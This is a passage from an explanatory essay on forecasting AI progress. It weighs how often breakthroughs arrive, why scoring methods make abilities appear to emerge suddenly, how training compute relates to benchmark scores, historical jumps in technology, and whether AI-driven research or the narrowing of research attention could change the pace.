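The data provide very little evidence for or against either guess, and the estimated rate depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Lu and colleagues count three in 14 years (AlexNet, the transformer and large language models), or about one every five years. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) names four methods that reshaped the field in the past decade, or one every two and a half years. Two of them, the transformer and large-scale pretraining, match Lu and colleagues' list fairly closely. The others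 are word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Under the stricter definition used here, AlexNet doesn't count because its main ideas were more than twenty years old, and large language models don't count because they are mostly larger transformers. That leaves the transformer, and perhaps reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which makes one or two breakthroughs in 14 years, or an average of one every 7 to 14 years.

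Agreeing on a list of breakthroughs wouldn't help much, because three events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If the true rate has been steady, three breakthroughs in 14 years are compatible with anything from one every 1.6 years to one every 23 years (a 95 percent confidence interval). Across that range, the five-year figure runs from 55 to 94 percent on Hassabis's view and from 20 to 90 percent on the sceptic's. Counting the 14 years from AlexNet, one of the three breakthroughs, also inflates the rate, since only two came after it.

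Besides, a breakthrough in AI might not be one that AGI requires. If breakthroughs come every five years and only half are needed for AGI, a needed one comes every ten years on average.

There is even less evidence on whether known methods are enough. Chess mainly required computing power and SAT solving required a new idea, but we can't estimate a probability from a handful of cases that people remember because they turned out well. A forecaster who finds all four rows of the table equally plausible could average them to get 54 percent. That would be a sensible probability to bet with, but it looks more precise than it is.

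An idea can also exist long before anyone can build a working system from it. Convolutional networks were around for more than twenty years before there were the chips and data that made AlexNet possible. Some of the necessary ideas may already be in print. Lu and colleagues think the seeds of the next cycle are "almost certainly already in the field", but that neither citations nor peer reviews reliably identify them. If so, the timing of the next breakthrough depends partly on when someone recognizes the value of an existing idea.

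### Why a predictable loss does not predict abilities

Developers often can't predict what a better model will be able to do, even when the method stays the same. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the word "emergent" for abilities that small models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. Arithmetic was one of their examples.

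In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If mistakes are independent, the scores are:

| Accuracy on each digit | All ten digits right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

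A model's accuracy on each digit of an answer can rise steadily with scale while its score for whole answers stays near zero and then jumps. A model with a 0.1 percent chance of answering each question correctly will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, so it will appear unable to do the task. Giving partial credit and using tests with more questions made many of these jumps disappear.

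People who use the model still care about the jump, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. The argument helps forecasters, who can measure accuracy on single digits, extend that curve and calculate when whole answers will start to be correct. But they have to know in advance which task to watch and how to divide it into parts they can score. That is easy for long addition, but nobody knows how to do it for inventing a useful mathematical device.

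Multiple-choice scoring also weakens the relationship between training compute and measured performance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traced this step by step in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. The first measure was the log probability a model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90 percent of the questions. The share fell to 40 percent when the measure compared the right answer only with the other options, and it fell further when the measure was simply whether the model chose correctly.

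Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2 percent and the most tempting wrong option 1 percent, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 6 and 8 percent. The probability of the right answer has tripled, as the trend predicted, but the model now gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a researcher also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change.

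Researchers disagree about how reliably they can predict benchmark performance. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy scales predictably with training compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still calls reliable prediction a challenge. Both could be right, because such predictions tend to work when one team trains all the models in the same way and to fail when the models differ in data and training.

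Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether pretraining compute predicts the highest scores that models reach. They used scores on six benchmarks from about 7,000 models, mostly with weights anyone can download. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed, then checked whether later models stayed below it. On four of the benchmarks, the share of later models below that score was within two percentage points of the expected 98 percent. Most of these checks looked only about three months ahead, but results were similar for models released up to March 2026.

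The main exception was mathematical reasoning, where the best score reachable with a given amount of compute kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on the hardest problems in the MATH test rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period they studied. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. They add that a qualitatively new way of training would raise the scores reachable with the same compute. Compute was therefore a poor predictor of scores on the kind of reasoning that new methods were improving fastest, though it worked fairly well where methods had stabilized.

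Pachocki's post for OpenAI shows how little a developer can foresee, even with its own data. OpenAI had been testing its models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, groundbreaking results began to appear one after another. Nobody had known in advance that they would appear at that loss. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities, whatever they are, at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

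These differences in loss look tiny. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that it gave the actual next token a probability of about 40 percent on average (strictly, the geometric mean). At a loss of 0.76 the probability is 47 percent, and at 0.69 it will be 50 percent. A forecaster can't tell from a change from 47 to 50 percent whether the next model will design drugs or just write better code. Pachocki sees this uncertainty as a reason for caution, and he wants companies to agree on levels of loss that they won't go below until they can understand and monitor their models better.

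### Do small advances average out?

One reply is that forecasters don't need to foresee individual advances, because there are so many. If 100 small improvements arrive in an average year, the actual number will be between 90 and 110 in about two years out of three, and total progress will look smooth. Averaging also makes abilities easier to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found performance on single tasks hard to predict, while combined results from dozens of benchmarks followed clearer trends. Capability indexes rely on the same effect.

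Averaging over many advances makes progress easier to forecast only if no single advance dominates. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that two changes accounted for most of the efficiency gains in language models, and two are too few to average out. A smooth index also doesn't show which abilities improved, which is what people most want to know. It might rise by ten points because models got a little better at everything, or because they learned to break into computer networks.

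Past technological trends give some idea of how often progress jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 trends, from ship sizes to explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that would be 100 years of progress in five, or a jump of 95 years. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and twelve contained one of at least a century that was also clearly out of line with the earlier trend. Ten events caused all of these large, clear jumps, which supplied about 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend. The researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so the figures are a loose upper bound for technology in general.

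Some of the ten events came from gradual progress crossing a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the whole way. When two pilots did so in 1919, they went about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. Grace thinks a careful observer could have predicted a similar jump when missiles first had the range to cross an ocean. The same kind of event occurs when a model's accuracy on individual digits improves slowly for years and then whole answers suddenly come out right.

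Other breakthroughs depended on new discoveries in basic science. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, also improved suddenly. Physicists thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, a kind of material nobody had expected to superconduct, and a year later a related ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin. After that, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.4. Nobody could have predicted either jump by extending the earlier trend.

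AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, either in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 or in image recognition when AlexNet appeared, though for images it had only two years of earlier results to compare. This is reassuring for people who forecast by extending trend lines, since even a famous advance like AlexNet put the field only a few years ahead.

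But a smooth trend can depend on new ideas. Language models improved steadily through the switch from LSTMs to transformers, yet Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the same progress would have become unaffordable without that switch. A forecaster who extends the trend is therefore assuming that new ideas will keep arriving about as often as before. The same assumption is explicit in the arrival model.

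### What could change the rate

Breakthroughs may come faster, most obviously because AI now does research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) singles out pure mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, where the problem, the proposed solutions and the decisive checks can all be handled on a computer, so the whole research cycle can run at machine speed. An early example was FunSearch, in which a language model wrote programs and an automatic evaluator scored them. It made the largest improvement in 20 years to a bound in the cap set problem, where the goal is to choose as many points as possible in a grid with no three in a line.

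Research on training methods can also be done entirely on computers, but the decisive test of a new method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. However, Pachocki notes that researchers in this field have often missed simple insights for years, which suggests that some good ideas have yet to be tried.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly with AI's help. This doesn't show that breakthroughs are arriving faster, because small refinements also raise the index METR used. Lim and colleagues' agents would mainly add such refinements, since they rarely changed strategy unless a person told them to. The October proofs that used new devices are better evidence that AI can supply new ideas, although people had already posed the questions they answered.

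If AI improves AI research, the improved AI could speed up research again. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain would lead to another 10 to 20 percent as large, so all the gains together would be only 11 to 25 percent larger than the first. Naam wrote this in September 2026, before OpenAI's mathematical release and METR's report, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Breakthroughs can still become more frequent without a self-sustaining loop. If AI doubled their rate once, from one every ten years to one every five, the five-year figure on Hassabis's view would rise from 62 to 72 percent.

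Lu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that each breakthrough attracts so much of the field's attention that fewer different ideas remain for the next one to combine. They measured how evenly researchers spread their attention by calculating a Gini coefficient for the main keywords in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword is equally common and close to 1 when a few account for almost all uses. It stayed at about 0.26 for decades, then rose to 0.33 between 2017, when the transformer was introduced, and 2025. AI's share of the papers rose from 40 to over 55 percent.

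Lu and colleagues also tried to count ideas, treating each noun that appeared in at least ten papers two years running as one idea. New nouns became more common after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and then tailed off. The number of nouns in use fell more sharply after the transformer than after AlexNet, and already seems to be bending downwards in the period of large language models, though they say it is too early to be sure. They found a similar cycle in structural biology after two major advances.

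For decades, most of the field had given up on neural networks, which now dominate it. The next breakthrough could also come from an unfashionable idea, which supports the worry about research narrowing. But the study measures this narrowing only indirectly, through nouns, and researchers can invent a new method using old words, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Study of 7.2 million papers*. Investment and computing power were growing in the same years, so we can't tell from the study whether the transformer caused the narrowing. The study also misses unpublished work inside companies.

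Some of the figures are also less dramatic than they sound. Researchers changed subfield about 919,000 times, and 54 percent of those moves were into AI. That share could still have been as high as 50 percent if as many people had left AI as joined it. Other subjects can also lose share without losing papers. If the total number of papers grew by more than a third while AI's share rose from 40 to 55 percent, the number of papers on everything else grew too. The study is a good reason to worry about narrowing, but weak evidence that narrowing has already slowed breakthroughs.

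Research done by AI could double the rate of breakthroughs, and the narrowing of attention could halve it, but forecasters would have trouble noticing either change. Suppose AI doubles the rate tomorrow, from one breakthrough every five years to two. Forecasters should then expect four breakthroughs over the next ten years instead of two. But even if exactly four arrived, that would be only about twice as probable under the new rate as under the old one.
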